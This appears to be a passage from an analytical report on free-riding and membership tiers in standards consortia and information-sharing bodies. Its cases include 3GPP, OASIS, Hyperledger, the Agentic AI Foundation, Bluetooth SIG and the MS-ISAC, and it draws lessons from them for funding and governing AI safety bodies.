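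In 3GPP, a member firm proposes a new feature, called a work item, and the other members decide at a meeting whether to support it. Supporters share responsibility for drafting the specification. Drafting took about 13 months on average and required substantial research. Members started 363 work items over the four years, but only 62 firms joined any work-item committee, about one in five of the 338 members 3GPP had in 2000.

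The work was also unevenly divided among the organisations that did take part. In the group responsible for radio access, 51 organisations supported at least one of the 64 work items. Most supported five or fewer, while the most active supported more than 30. Supporters were on average larger than other members, sent more people to each meeting and held more patents. The firms that proposed work items were larger still.

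These counts are the best evidence here of how common nominal membership can be, but they probably overstate it. Members could also contribute by attending meetings, commenting on specifications or chairing groups, and some were consultancies that may have had little to add to a radio specification. Bar and Leiponen cite Schmidt and Werle, who held that many members of standards bodies come to learn about new technologies and adjust their own plans. They also cite Waguespack and Fleming, who found that start-ups were more likely to be bought or to go public if they attended standards meetings. The totals do not separate start-ups that only listen from large equipment manufacturers that do the same, although the manufacturers are much closer to free-riding.

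Patents only partly explain why the others worked. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can build to the standard without using the patented technology, so its owner may collect royalties from every manufacturer. By 2005, just 18 firms had made all 837 declarations of essential patents and other rights for the 3GPP system, so at least 44 of the 62 firms that joined committees had declared none. A firm can evidently also hold a strong patent position without doing much of the committee work, since Qualcomm had declared more than 200 and yet supported fewer work items than the average firm in the study.

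Bar and Leiponen looked for other motives in the choices of 44 firms for which they had enough information. They left out two committees of unusual size and recorded whether each firm supported each of the remaining 62. Firms gave their support in about 12% of these 2,728 decisions. The analysis compared each firm's choices across committees, so permanent differences between firms could not produce the results.

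The first motive they tested was access to other firms' knowledge through shared contacts. They counted two firms as directly connected if both had supported the same work item, and as indirectly connected if they only had a partner in common. The first committee consisted of InterDigital, Nokia, NTT DoCoMo, Siemens and Vodafone, and the second of Ericsson, NEC, Nokia and Siemens. Motorola joined neither. Joining the second would have given it direct connections to all four members and, through Nokia and Siemens, indirect connections to InterDigital, NTT DoCoMo and Vodafone.

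Firms avoided new partners but liked well-connected ones. Each new direct connection that a committee would bring cut the odds of joining by 77%, while each new indirect connection raised them by 17%. At these rates, a firm needed about nine new indirect connections to make up for one new direct connection. A second statistical method puts the figure nearer fourteen. Bar and Leiponen's explanation is that engineers need effort to learn to work with people from an unfamiliar company, but no extra effort to get information from a partner's other contacts. The 77% drop could also mean that firms like to keep working with existing partners, since every supporter who isn't a new partner is an existing one.

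Firms were also more likely to join when their patents lay in different fields from those of the firm that had proposed the work item. Bar and Leiponen measured this by comparing how each firm's patents were spread over 15 classes of wireless technology. The result suggests that firms joined to learn from others with different expertise, because firms that joined mainly to watch their closest competitors should have preferred committees led by firms with similar patents. This evidence is indirect, since the records show who joined whom but not what they told each other.

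These private returns matter for a joint body because they go to the members that do the work. A firm can get the technology by reading the finished specification, but it can't get a year of regular contact with engineers at Ericsson or Nokia that way. Inactive members miss this benefit by not doing the work, so 3GPP doesn't need an access rule to withhold it from them.

3GPP also had a minimum participation rule. A committee needed at least four supporters to form, according to *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2009), an earlier version of the study. Most committees had four or five supporters, though ten committees had nine or ten. In a committee of exactly four, any supporter could stop the project by refusing to support it, so none could leave the work to the other three. The small committees fit what Kosfeld and colleagues' theory predicts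 for selfish players, but they could equally reflect a shortage of skilled engineers or the difficulty of drafting a document with ten companies.

The study has two gaps where free-riding would matter most. Bar and Leiponen could not observe proposals that failed because too few firms supported them. Their statistical analysis includes only firms that supported at least one work item, so it explains how active members chose between committees but not why most members joined none. A firm's name on the list of supporters also does not prove that its engineers did a fair share of the drafting.

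### Patents and too much research

*Joint innovation in ICT standards* (Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann, 2012) shows that firms can also do too much when they expect royalties. In its model, firms develop technologies that may become part of a standard. Adding patented technology raises the standard's value, but each addition is worth less than the one before.

Firms can earn money from the standard in two ways. Owners of essential patents receive a share *r* of its value as royalties, divided in proportion to the number of essential patents each owns. Companies that sell products built to the standard receive the rest, in proportion to their market shares. If the standard is worth *v*, a firm with a fraction *p* of the essential patents and a fraction *s* of the market receives *v* × [*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *s*]. More research by one firm raises *v*, which benefits everybody, but it also raises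 that firm's *p*, which lowers the other patent owners' fractions.

A numerical example shows how the balance between these effects depends on *r*. Suppose ten firms have equal market shares, a unit of research costs 1, every patent enters the standard, and the standard is worth 20 times the square root of the total research. Together the firms would do best with 100 units, which would produce a standard worth 200. If each firm chooses for itself, the model gives these results:

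| Share of value going to patent owners | Total research | Royalties | Standard's value minus research cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 20% | 21 | 18 | 71 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 237 | 246 | 71 |
| 100% | 361 | 380 | 19 |

Without royalties, each firm gets back only a tenth of the value its research creates, so firms do hardly any. With royalties at 80%, the firms spend 137 units more than they should, which adds only 108 units to the standard's value. Each firm does the extra research mostly to take royalties from the others. The turning point is at exactly 50% because the curve is a square root, and a different curve would move it. In general, Baron and colleagues find that firms do too little research when total royalties are less than the total cost of research, and too much when royalties exceed that cost.

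Nobody publishes total royalties and research costs, so the authors inferred which situation a real standard was in by checking whether companies that do research but sell no products took part. Such a company earns only royalties, so in the model it takes part only when royalties more than cover the cost of research. Its presence therefore suggests a patent race.

They then examined what happens when a firm joins one of the informal consortia in which companies agree on a technical plan before or during the official standards process. A member has a better idea of which technologies the standard will include and can stop working on the rest. A preliminary version, Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann (2011), *R&D coordination in standard setting organizations*, describes a sample of 578 standards and 242 companies from 1992 to 2008. They measured research by the number of patents each company filed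 in a standard's technical field.

In the preliminary results, firms that joined a consortium filed more patents where the model indicated too little research and fewer where it indicated too much. In the 2012 version, joining usually went with a strong increase in filings, but in apparent patent races the effect was smaller and only sometimes negative. Consortia thus seem to encourage research where firms would otherwise free-ride, but they are less reliable at stopping patent races.

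Patent filings are an imperfect measure of useful research, especially when firms file them to collect royalties. The sample also leaves out the most complete free riders, because it counts a company as a contributor to a standard only if it has declared an essential patent. The classification of standards assumes the model is right about why pure research companies take part.

*Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia*, by Baron and Pohlmann, found that companies specialising in the same parts of a standard were more likely to belong to the same consortium. At 3GPP, by contrast, firms preferred committees led by companies with different expertise, perhaps because the two kinds of group serve different purposes. Official standards bodies are bad at settling disputes between companies that each want their own technology chosen, and these disputes can delay a standard for a long time. Rivals may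 therefore meet in a consortium first to reach a compromise and avoid duplicating research. The study infers this purpose from who joined with whom and does not directly measure how many disputes the consortia settled.

A safety body could face the same difficulty if a developer sent many engineers to write the body's tests so that its own models would pass them. The developer would have an excellent attendance record, but its work might make the tests worse. Counting contributions can identify members that do nothing, but someone still has to judge whether the contributions are useful.

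### OASIS changes its patent rules

In April 2005 OASIS, a consortium that writes standards for exchanging data between software systems, changed its patent policy. Under the old policy, patent owners could charge royalties on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms for patents needed to implement a standard. The new policy let each technical committee choose between royalty-free licensing and terms that still allowed royalties. In the model above, *r* fell to zero only in committees that chose royalty-free licensing.

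Stoll (2014), in *Are You Still in?*, treated the new policy as a move to royalty-free licensing and used survival analysis to study how the membership changed. The method comes from medical research, where it is used to compare how long people live after different treatments. Applied to a consortium, it compares how long members stay, and it can account for those that are still members when the data end.

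Significantly fewer new members joined after the change. A larger share of those that did were non-profit research organisations and systems integrators, which combine other companies' products into working systems for customers. Companies that make physical goods stayed in the consortium longer. These shifts would make sense if organisations judged the rule by how it affected them. A systems integrator gains from free licences and probably has few royalties to lose, whereas a company that earns money from patents may lose much of its reason to join.

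The rule was meant to change how patent owners behave, but it may also have changed which organisations became members. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a body has five members that each contribute 10 and five that each contribute 2. It adopts a stricter rule, which leads two of the large contributors to leave and every remaining member to contribute 1 more. The body's total falls from 60 to 48, but the average contribution stays at 6, so comparing averages would reveal neither the departures nor the increase in each remaining member's contribution.

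Losing members can be worthwhile if they were holding back the work. Stoll expects royalty-free rules to speed up the writing and adoption of standards, partly because patent owners can no longer demand high payments from companies that have already built products to the standard. But important contributors may leave or never join. For a safety body, the equivalent would be a rule requiring every member to share its safety research. This would attract developers with little research of their own, but those with the most to share might stay out.

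Stoll reports a correlation, and a single organisation with a single date of change is limited evidence that the rule caused it. Other events around 2005 could have affected who wanted to join OASIS. Membership figures are also a poor measure of work. How much a drop in new members matters depends on whether the missing ones would have written the specifications or only listened.

### Effort and the behaviour of peers

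Members of a consortium may also base their effort on what others appear to be doing. Fonti, Maoret and Whitbred (2017), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Party Alliances*, studied this in a research consortium of 40 universities, companies and government agencies, and also ran two experiments. They asked how members' effort related to their opinion of the consortium as a whole and of the organisations most like themselves.

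Members held back less when they saw their peers collaborating. Peers here are organisations of the same kind, so universities looked mainly to other universities and companies to other companies. In a large alliance, a member can't easily find out who did what, so it may judge the normal level of effort from the few partners it can observe and understand. This resembles the decline of contributions in the public goods games, except that members compared themselves with a subgroup.

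Members held back most when they thought the consortium was doing either very badly or very well. Those that thought it was failing did not want to waste resources, or to look foolish by working while others did nothing. Those that thought it was very successful could enjoy the results without contributing, and some may have believed that their help would make little difference. The literature calls the first kind of withdrawal defensive defection and the second offensive defection.

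Fonti and colleagues define free-riding as any withholding of effort, even without a selfish motive, such as when a member doesn't identify with the project. This is broader than the definition used here. A member that works less because it expects nothing useful from a failing consortium isn't benefiting from others' work. Only the high end of the U clearly fits the narrower definition.

Managers of a joint body should respond differently depending on why members contribute little. If members have pulled back because they think the body is failing, visible progress on one project might bring them back, while a penalty might lead them to resign. If they are relying on its success, more good news could lead them to do even less, and the managers would do better to show each member what its own contribution adds. Publishing attendance and contributions by type of member could help in both cases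 if most members of each type contribute. If most companies of one type do nothing, the rest would see from the published record that this is normal.

The sample is small, at 40 organisations in one consortium, and a consortium that mixes universities with government agencies may work differently from an alliance of direct competitors. The survey also doesn't show which came first, because an organisation that has already stopped contributing may excuse this by assuming that its peers are no better. The experiments help establish the direction of cause, but their participants were not responsible for a real organisation's budget or staff over several years.

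If the U shape carries over to AI safety bodies, a long period without accidents could weaken them. Members might conclude that the body was doing well enough without their best engineers. The decline would be hard to notice at first, because members would still pay their dues and earlier work would still protect them.

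## Consortia with a price list: Hyperledger, the Agentic AI Foundation and Bluetooth

At 3GPP, the members that drafted specifications gained contacts and knowledge that the others missed. Consortia that run mainly on dues have to make their expensive tiers worth buying in other ways, usually with board seats, publicity and early information. Many publish their prices, so anyone can work out what a member saves and gives up by choosing a cheaper tier.

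### Hyperledger's attrition slides

Hyperledger was a consortium that developed blockchain software for businesses. A blockchain is a record that a network of computers keeps jointly, so companies can share it without any one of them controlling it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects, announced the consortium in December 2015 with 21 founding members, according to Hyperledger (2020).

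Two years later Reuters saw slides titled "member attrition" from a Hyperledger board meeting. According to Fortune's *Blockchain Consortium Hyperledger Loses Members, Funding*, which carried the Reuters report, more than 15 members had cut their financial support or left in the previous few months. The exchange operators CME Group and Deutsche Börse were to move from premier to general membership at the end of January 2018. R3, a consortium of banks with its own blockchain software, planned to do the same later that year. CoinDesk's *State of Blockchain* (2018) lists these three downgrades and 15 cancellations by other organisations.

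Premier members paid $250,000 a year and got a seat on the governing board, while general members paid between $5,000 and $50,000 depending on their size. Each downgrade saved the company between $200,000 and $245,000 a year, and the three together cost Hyperledger at least $600,000 a year. Replacing $600,000 would have taken 12 new general members at the top rate or 120 at the bottom rate.

Brian Behlendorf, the executive director, replied that the group had seen "tremendous growth in membership" during 2017. He said some founding members had shifted their spending priorities but remained, while others that "never really engaged" had decided not to renew. Hyperledger grew from 142 members in May 2017 (Hyperledger, *Leading open blockchain initiative adds diverse set of members*, 2017) to 183 in November (Linux Foundation, *Hyperledger Announces 14 New Members*, 2017). But of the 14 organisations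 that joined in November, 11 were general members and three were associates, a class that is free for approved non-profits, open source projects and government bodies. The 11 general members would have paid at most $550,000 in total, less than Hyperledger lost from the three downgrades.

New premier members did more to restore the budget. *Hyperledger Adds Cisco as a Premier Member* (Linux Foundation, 2017) lists 19 premier members in July 2017, when Cisco had just moved up from general membership. Baidu and Tradeshift joined over the next few months, and Deutsche Bank followed in May 2018. *Hyperledger Adds Deutsche Bank as Premier Member* (Linux Foundation, 2018) again lists 19 premier members, including all 16 from the earlier list that had not downgraded.

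| Date | Premier members | All members |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 17 | 142 |
| July 2017 | 19 | more than 145 |
| End of January 2018 | 18 | more than 180 |
| May 2018 | 19 | more than 230 |
| September 2024 (successor body) | 4 | more than 100 |

The recovery didn't last. In 2024 the Linux Foundation merged Hyperledger into a broader body called LF Decentralized Trust, and Linux Foundation (2024) lists only Accenture, DTCC, Hitachi and the newcomer Hedera as premier members. By January 2026 the premier members were DTCC, Hedera, Shielded Technologies and OpenAssets (Linux Foundation, 2026). Linea, a blockchain network, has since become the fifth. Of the 19 premier members in May 2018, only DTCC, which settles trades in American securities, remains one. At list prices, total premier dues have fallen from $4.75 million a year to $1.25 million.

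### What the premier fee bought

Under the Linux Foundation's *Hyperledger Foundation Charter* (2016), as last amended in 2022, each premier member appoints one representative to the governing board, which approves the budget. General members elect one representative for every ten of them, up to two. If the same terms applied in May 2018, the 19 premier members had 19 votes, the 200 or so other members shared two, and the chair of the technical committee had one. A company that paid the extra $200,000 a year for premier membership therefore got one of the 22 votes.

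Premier members also vote on the marketing committee and get more prominent publicity. They don't have to do much in return. If a representative misses two board meetings in a row, the board stops counting them towards its quorum until they next attend, so a premier member can be inactive without preventing the others from making decisions.

Hyperledger releases its code for free under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Non-members can also propose additions. In the ten-firm example, this corresponds to a basic tier that receives nearly all of the shared benefit. Companies had reason to pay the premier price only for the private benefits of a board seat and publicity.

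For the first six months, each premier member could also appoint someone to the technical steering committee, under an early charter text preserved in Hyperledger's *TSC Decision Log 2020* (2020). R3, CME and Deutsche Börse had employees on the first committee, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Blockchain Effort for the Enterprise Elects Leadership Positions*. After that, the premier tier no longer guaranteed a technical seat, so by 2017 the same $250,000 bought less than it had at the start.

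IBM gained technical influence after the automatic seats ended. CoinDesk (2019) reported that IBM employees, including one at its subsidiary Red Hat, had won six of the committee's 11 seats, up from two the year before, and that this raised concerns about IBM's influence. IBM paid premier dues, but so did many companies with no seat. It had also contributed the code for Fabric, the consortium's biggest project. A company that wanted to shape the software was therefore better off supplying engineers than paying for the top tier.

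### Why the three companies downgraded

CME and Deutsche Börse could easily afford the $250,000 premier fee. R3 was under more strain. Goldman Sachs and Santander had left it, and it had cut its fundraising goal by $50 million, according to Finextra's *R3 shakeout continues as Santander bows out*. But the reduced goal was still $150 million, or 600 times the fee. Nothing in the reports suggests political or legal pressure either.

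Lost interest would explain R3's downgrade well. R3 launched version 2.0 of Corda, its own blockchain software, in the same quarter, so its premier dues would have helped fund a competitor. Companies had joined several blockchain consortia while it was unclear which would succeed, and they were now choosing between them. Finextra described the field as overheated and expected more departures. JP Morgan left R3 in 2017 but remained a premier member of Hyperledger.

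Free-riding is harder to establish because there was not yet much to free-ride on. Hyperledger had only that year released its first version for business use, and Reuters noted that no large-scale project yet ran on blockchain. A company that wanted only the software could also have left and used it for free. By staying as general members, the three companies kept paying for meetings, the right to call themselves members and a say in electing the two general representatives. They seem more likely to have been keeping an eye on the technology than to have already depended on it.

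CME and Deutsche Börse may still have expected Hyperledger to succeed without their money. The slides and the companies' statements don't show whether they kept building with its code. But the other 16 premier members could also have paid less and kept the software, and none of them did so in the following months. The downgrades did not set off the chain of departures that the ten-firm example allows for. Lost interest is therefore the best explanation for R3 and the likelier one for the two exchanges. The price list let them pay less without leaving.

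The later decline also suggests that members mostly left rather than moved to cheaper tiers, because total membership shrank along with premier membership. Price can't explain the fall, because the premier fee is still $250,000, according to LF Decentralized Trust. Premier membership did shrink faster than the total, so some of the companies that left may have downgraded first. The comparison is rough, since the successor also absorbed members of the Trust Over IP Foundation.

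The companies that still pay the top price tend to have a large stake in the project. Hedera brought its entire codebase when it joined, and OpenAssets plans to contribute standards for its line of business. TheCryptoUpdates' *Linea Joins Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust as Premier Member* reports that Linea is contributing its core technology. A company whose product becomes a shared project has much more to gain from a board seat than a bank that is only testing the idea.

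A minimum term can delay downgrades. Another Linux Foundation project makes premier members commit to two years at the start. A two-year term would hardly have helped Hyperledger, because the three companies had already been members for about that long. It would mainly give a new body two years of predictable income in which to produce something members want to keep.

### The Agentic AI Foundation's tiers

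The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to manage open software and standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other programs. The new foundation's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The foundation is more a technical consortium than a safety body, although its working groups cover security, identity and risk.

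The Agentic AI Foundation's founding Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to NinjaTech AI, which also joined. Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, so in the dues below, the higher price is for companies that don't already belong to it.

| Tier | Dues | Votes and seats |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight members) | $350,000–370,000 | A board seat each |
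| Gold | $200,000–220,000 | Can stand for a shared board seat |
| Silver, 5,000 or more staff | $75,000–95,000 | No board seat; can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Silver, 2,000–4,999 staff | $40,000–55,000 | Same |
| Silver, 500–1,999 staff | $20,000–35,000 | Same |
| Silver, 100–499 staff | $10,000–20,000 | Same |
| Silver, under 100 staff | $5,000–10,000 | Same |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities, government bodies) | Free | No vote or board seat |

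The foundation counts the staff of the ultimate parent company, so a large corporation can't save money by having a small subsidiary join.

A company with more than 5,000 staff saves $125,000 by choosing Silver over Gold, and would save $275,000 by choosing Silver over Platinum if a Platinum place were open. These savings are the same whether or not the company already belongs to the Linux Foundation.

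By choosing Silver over Gold, the company gives up its chance of the shared board seat, early access to the foundation's initiatives and reports, an annual strategy meeting with leadership, and the gatherings for Gold and Platinum members every two or three months. It also loses access to a Linux Foundation programme that deters lawsuits from patent owners that make no products of their own. Compared with Platinum, it gives up a guaranteed board seat and a seat on the Technical Committee, which defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The board filled this committee with one representative from each Platinum member (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

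A Silver member still gets most of what a software company needs for its products. It can join working groups and suggest new ones, and it has a seat on the publicity committee. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and the projects are open source. In February 2026 only Platinum and Gold members chaired working groups, but the foundation now lists Silver members as eligible too, which removes one reason to pay for Gold.

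The shared board seat is also a weak reason to become a Gold member. Early in 2026, Zhong Wu of Shopify represented all the Gold members on the board. With at least 26 of them, an average member has less than a 4% chance of winning the seat. For that chance alone to justify the extra $125,000, a large company would have to value the seat at more than $3.25 million. Gold members presumably pay the extra for the meetings and publicity, or because they want the foundation to be well funded.

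Some Gold members are very large, including Huawei, with about 208,000 employees, and JPMorgan Chase, with more than 63,000 technologists, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Both could have joined as Silver members for $75,000 if they already belonged to the Linux Foundation. American Express and Hitachi are also Gold members. They and JPMorgan were premier members of Hyperledger in 2018, but none of the three is a premier member of its successor today. The three companies evidently still have money for consortia and are now willing to spend it on AI agents, which supports the view that Hyperledger lost members mainly because interest in blockchain faded.

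### How many members sit in each tier

The foundation had 190 members in May 2026, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Eight were Platinum. It had announced 18 new Gold and 79 new Silver members in February, and it added 4 Gold, 27 Silver and 12 Associate members in May. At least four founding members were also Gold, namely Adyen, Arcade.dev, Cisco and Shopify. If nobody left or changed tier in those months, the membership was:

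| Tier | Members in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 |
| Gold | at least 26 |
| Silver | at least 106 |
| Associate | at least 12 |
| Other members below Platinum, nearly all founders | 38 |

More than half of the members were therefore Silver. This isn't evidence of downgrading, because the distribution shows only the tier at which each company joined. Most Silver members may never have considered Gold, which costs a company with fewer than 100 staff 40 times as much. Mistral AI, a French developer, joined as a Silver member in February, when the founders already held all eight Platinum places, so its tier doesn't show that it was unwilling to pay more.

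Renewals will be more informative, and if memberships run for a year, the founders will decide in December 2026 whether to pay again. A large Gold member that moved to Silver but kept building MCP into its products would be a better example of free-riding than any of the three companies at Hyperledger, because many companies already rely on MCP. Counting departures by tier, as Hyperledger's staff did on their slides, would show whether the Gold tier is losing members even as total membership rises.

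### Scarce seats as an inducement

The foundation now marks Platinum membership as "not available". The limit of eight Platinum members keeps the board small enough to make decisions, but it makes a downgrade hard to reverse. If OpenAI gave up its place to save money, another developer could take it, and OpenAI could return only when a place became vacant. Hyperledger's charter allows up to 21 premier members, and the consortium had 19 or fewer in 2017 and 2018. If the limit already applied then, CME could have moved back up at any time in those years.

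With a waiting list, the foundation also loses no income when a Platinum member leaves, because the next company pays the same dues. In the ten-firm example each downgrade reduces the shared work, but here a replacement would maintain it. The limit does mean that the foundation gives up dues from companies that would have paid for a ninth or tenth place. At the lower list price, eight Platinum members bring in $2.8 million, while 26 Gold members bring in $5.2 million.

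The limit on Platinum seats discourages members from stepping down only while other companies want those seats. If interest in AI agents fell as interest in blockchain did, a Platinum member could step down without worrying that a competitor would take its seat. The limit would then have no effect when the foundation most needed to keep its members.

A limited top tier also gives its members power over everyone else. The eight Platinum members have a board seat each and fill the Technical Committee, so they can decide which new projects the foundation accepts. A company with a competing standard might have to persuade its competitors to accept it. In a safety body, top-tier members would also have power over the tests their own models must pass. Hyperledger reduced this problem by separating technical seats from dues after six months, though this also gave companies less reason to remain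 premier members. A safety body could still reserve board seats for its largest contributors if it had independent experts write the tests.

### Bluetooth charges for the product

Bluetooth SIG, the industry group that owns the Bluetooth name and manages its wireless standard, charges its Adopter members no annual dues but still collects money from them. Associate members pay annual dues. If an Associate doesn't renew, the group automatically moves it to the Adopter tier the day after its membership ends and emails all the company's user accounts, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Downgrading your Membership*. A company that forgets to renew therefore doesn't stay in the higher tier, unlike Updegrove's "lost" members elsewhere.

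The downgraded company can no longer take part in working groups and policy committees or see specifications early. It also loses the discount that Associates get on product qualification, in which a company shows that a new product meets the specification before selling it as a Bluetooth product.

Because of the discount, downgrading may not save a company money. Suppose, to use invented figures, that qualifying a product costs an Adopter $10,000 and an Associate $5,000, and that Associates also pay dues of $30,000 a year. A company that launches two products a year pays $20,000 as an Adopter and $40,000 as an Associate, so downgrading saves it $20,000. A company that launches ten pays $100,000 as an Adopter and $80,000 as an Associate, so downgrading would cost it $20,000, even if it had no use for working groups or early specifications. The two tiers cost the same at six products a year.

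Free-riding in the market, which Weiss and Toyofuku found with 10BASE-T, is much harder under such a system. A maker of Bluetooth headphones must join to get the licence, and pays again for each product it qualifies. Its payments rise with its use of the standard, which seems fairer than charging every company the same. A firm that joins but never launches a product pays almost nothing and gains little from the others' work.

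The fees raise money but don't get Adopters to do any of the drafting. Unlike Silver members of the Agentic AI Foundation, Adopters can't join the working groups, so it would be unfair to call them free riders for not doing that work. Some Adopters with good engineers and few products might be more useful in a working group than as a source of fees, but the group loses their help unless they pay to become Associates.

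### Could a safety body sell a mark?

The system depends on a benefit that customers want and Bluetooth SIG can withhold. Customers, shops and phone makers expect wireless headphones to work with phones. A company that used the Bluetooth name without a licence would risk a lawsuit, and anyone could find its product on sale. By contrast, an AI model is no less useful to its buyer without a safety certificate. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could also fall on people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to insist on a certificate than on compatible headphones.

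A bank or hospital that would be liable for an AI system's mistakes might still refuse to buy uncertified models, and an insurer could charge more to cover them. If enough large customers required certificates, a safety body could charge developers for each one and give contributing members a discount, much as Bluetooth SIG does. But certificates tied to sales would miss models that a developer uses only internally, which can also cause accidents. The body would also have to decide which updates to a released model require a new certificate, and a high fee would tempt developers to describe a new model as a minor update.

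Fees per certificate also give the certifying body a reason to be lenient, because it earns more when more models pass. Bluetooth SIG has some protection against this, since customers quickly notice when products don't connect, which damages the group's reputation. But a model that should have failed a safety test may work well for years before it causes an accident. A safety body could reduce the conflict of interest by charging for each test whether or not the model passes, though developers might still prefer a body with easier tests if they had a choice.

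Companies want their agents to connect to other companies' tools, so a mark for products that follow MCP correctly would have commercial value. In April 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed early access to conformance programmes, which test whether products follow a standard, among the benefits of Gold membership. Nalley describes how attackers can trick MCP users into granting unauthorised access, and says MCP's maintainers are working on conformance tests as part of the solution. If the tests for a compatibility mark included protection against such attacks, companies would have a commercial reason to add it.

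This would work for the security of connections between agents and tools. It would do little about a model that helped someone make a weapon, since such a model could follow MCP perfectly. MCP is open, so a company could also build a compatible product without the mark. The foundation could try to make the mark compulsory for using the standard, but companies adopted MCP on open terms and might resist. When OASIS changed its licensing terms after years of operation, fewer new members joined. A body that wants to charge for use would therefore probably do better to start before companies rely on free access.

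## A free service that began to charge: the MS-ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns state and local governments in the United States about cyberattacks and helps them respond. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, runs it. Its members include cities, school districts, hospitals, libraries and police departments. New York state launched and funded the MS-ISAC in 2003, and about ten states soon took part, according to Inside Cybersecurity. A federal agreement followed in 2004, and members paid nothing for about twenty years.

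Federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, and the MS-ISAC began to rely on fees. By the following June it had lost about 70% of its members. Some may have valued the service but been unwilling to pay for it, while others had no money, had already closed their budgets, or had little use for it.

### How members protect one another

When one member reports an unfamiliar attack, the MS-ISAC helps it recover and alerts the others. The MS-ISAC also runs a round-the-clock security operations centre and blocks members' connections to malicious websites. In March 2026, shortly after the conflict in Iran began, it warned 57 organisations in under an hour that Iran-linked groups might attack them, according to *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026). Carlos Kizzee is the CIS executive responsible for the MS-ISAC's strategy.

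Reporting an attack helps other members more than the member that reports it, which has already been harmed and may not want to admit it. A member could therefore read everyone else's warnings and report nothing, as an AI developer could in a scheme for sharing safety incidents. The MS-ISAC reduces this free-riding by collecting much of its data automatically. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that the data come from about 400,000 security programs on members' devices, nearly 1,100 sensors that detect intrusions, and thousands of users of the website-blocking service. A town that uses these tools contributes data without deciding whether to report each attack.

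Members that paid nothing under the old arrangement were therefore not necessarily free riders. Many supplied data, while the federal government supplied the money. Charging them can also harm the members that stay, because a town that leaves over the fee stops sharing its data. Expulsion did similar harm in the experiment, since most of the people expelled had been contributing something.

### The end of federal funding

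Free membership grew from 10,000 organisations at the end of 2020 to 14,000 in 2022, according to the Center for Internet Security (CIS) in *The MS-ISAC Is Now More Than 14K Members Strong*. In March 2025 the federal government cancelled $10 million in funding for work it called redundant. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) describes this as about half of the MS-ISAC's budget, but Cybersecurity Dive puts the whole federal agreement at $48.5 million a year, so the sources seem to be counting different things. CIS covered part of the gap with about $1 million a month of its own money until the rest of the federal funding ended in September.

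CIS now sells membership to single organisations, at five prices that depend on their annual budgets, and to whole states, at prices that depend on population. Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives these prices:

| Membership | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Single organisation, budget under $25 million | $1,495 |
| Single organisation, budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
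| Statewide, population under 1 million | $175,000 |
| Statewide, population of 15–25 million | $850,000 |

A statewide membership covers state agencies and every eligible local body. States can also buy a cheaper membership that covers only their own agencies, which leaves local governments to pay for their own memberships.

CIS offered several discounts. Organisations that joined before September 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, and a later promotion took 20% off. Organisations with budgets under $25 million can ask for a free first year if they can't afford the fee.

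Organisations that don't pay still get some information, but later than members do. According to the *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes some analysis about two weeks after members receive it, and security advisories typically within 72 hours. A two-week-old report may still help a town plan its defences, but it is of little use against an attack spreading today.

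In February 2026 Kizzee described another free option, MS-ISAC Connect. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* reported that it would let any organisation, dues-paying or not, meet peers, attend events and see any data the centre generates. On those terms, Connect would have removed one of the main reasons to pay. CIS's sign-up page now describes it more modestly, as a "first look" for applicants while they complete their membership.

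### Who counts as a member

Estimates of membership under the free model range from about 18,000 to just over 19,000. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) gives the most exact figure, 18,574 on the day the funding ended. Later counts are harder to compare because statewide memberships cover many organisations.

| Date | States and territories | Local bodies with their own membership | Local bodies under statewide purchases |
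|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 24, of which 16 statewide (some not yet final) | about 3,000 | not reported |
| Mid-June 2026 | 23, of which 15 statewide | about 2,700 | 2,895 |
| November 2026 | 16 statewide; others not reported | not reported | not reported |

The June figures add up to 5,618 members. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026), CIS celebrated passing 5,000 members at about the same time. The two accounts agree only if the 2,895 local bodies whose states paid for them count as members. Without those bodies, the MS-ISAC had about 2,720 members. Kizzee wrote of "steady growth" because he was counting from the start of the paid model, while Cybersecurity Dive compared the total with membership under the free model and found a 70% loss.

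CIS has also claimed that its statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 eligible organisations, "far surpassing" the old peak of just over 19,000 members. But the 28,000 include organisations that have not joined. A local body whose state has paid must still enrol and accept an agreement, and only about one in ten of the 28,000 seems to have done so by June.

### Why members left

Each of the main explanations fits at least one state. Washington left because of a budget deficit, and its departure ended coverage for nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and concluded that membership was not "an effective return on investment". In StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), Mississippi's head of information security said the new fees had arrived after the state set its budget. Mississippi was nevertheless on the February list of states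 that had bought or were about to buy statewide membership.

Closed budgets probably explain only a small part of the states' reluctance to buy statewide membership. If they were the main obstacle, many more states should have joined once they could plan for the fee. CIS hoped for this in July 2026, when many states began a new budget year, but the number of statewide memberships rose only from 15 in June to 16 in November. That small rise may understate the effect of the new budgets, because some states may have chosen to cover only their agencies, and new purchases may have replaced cancelled ones.

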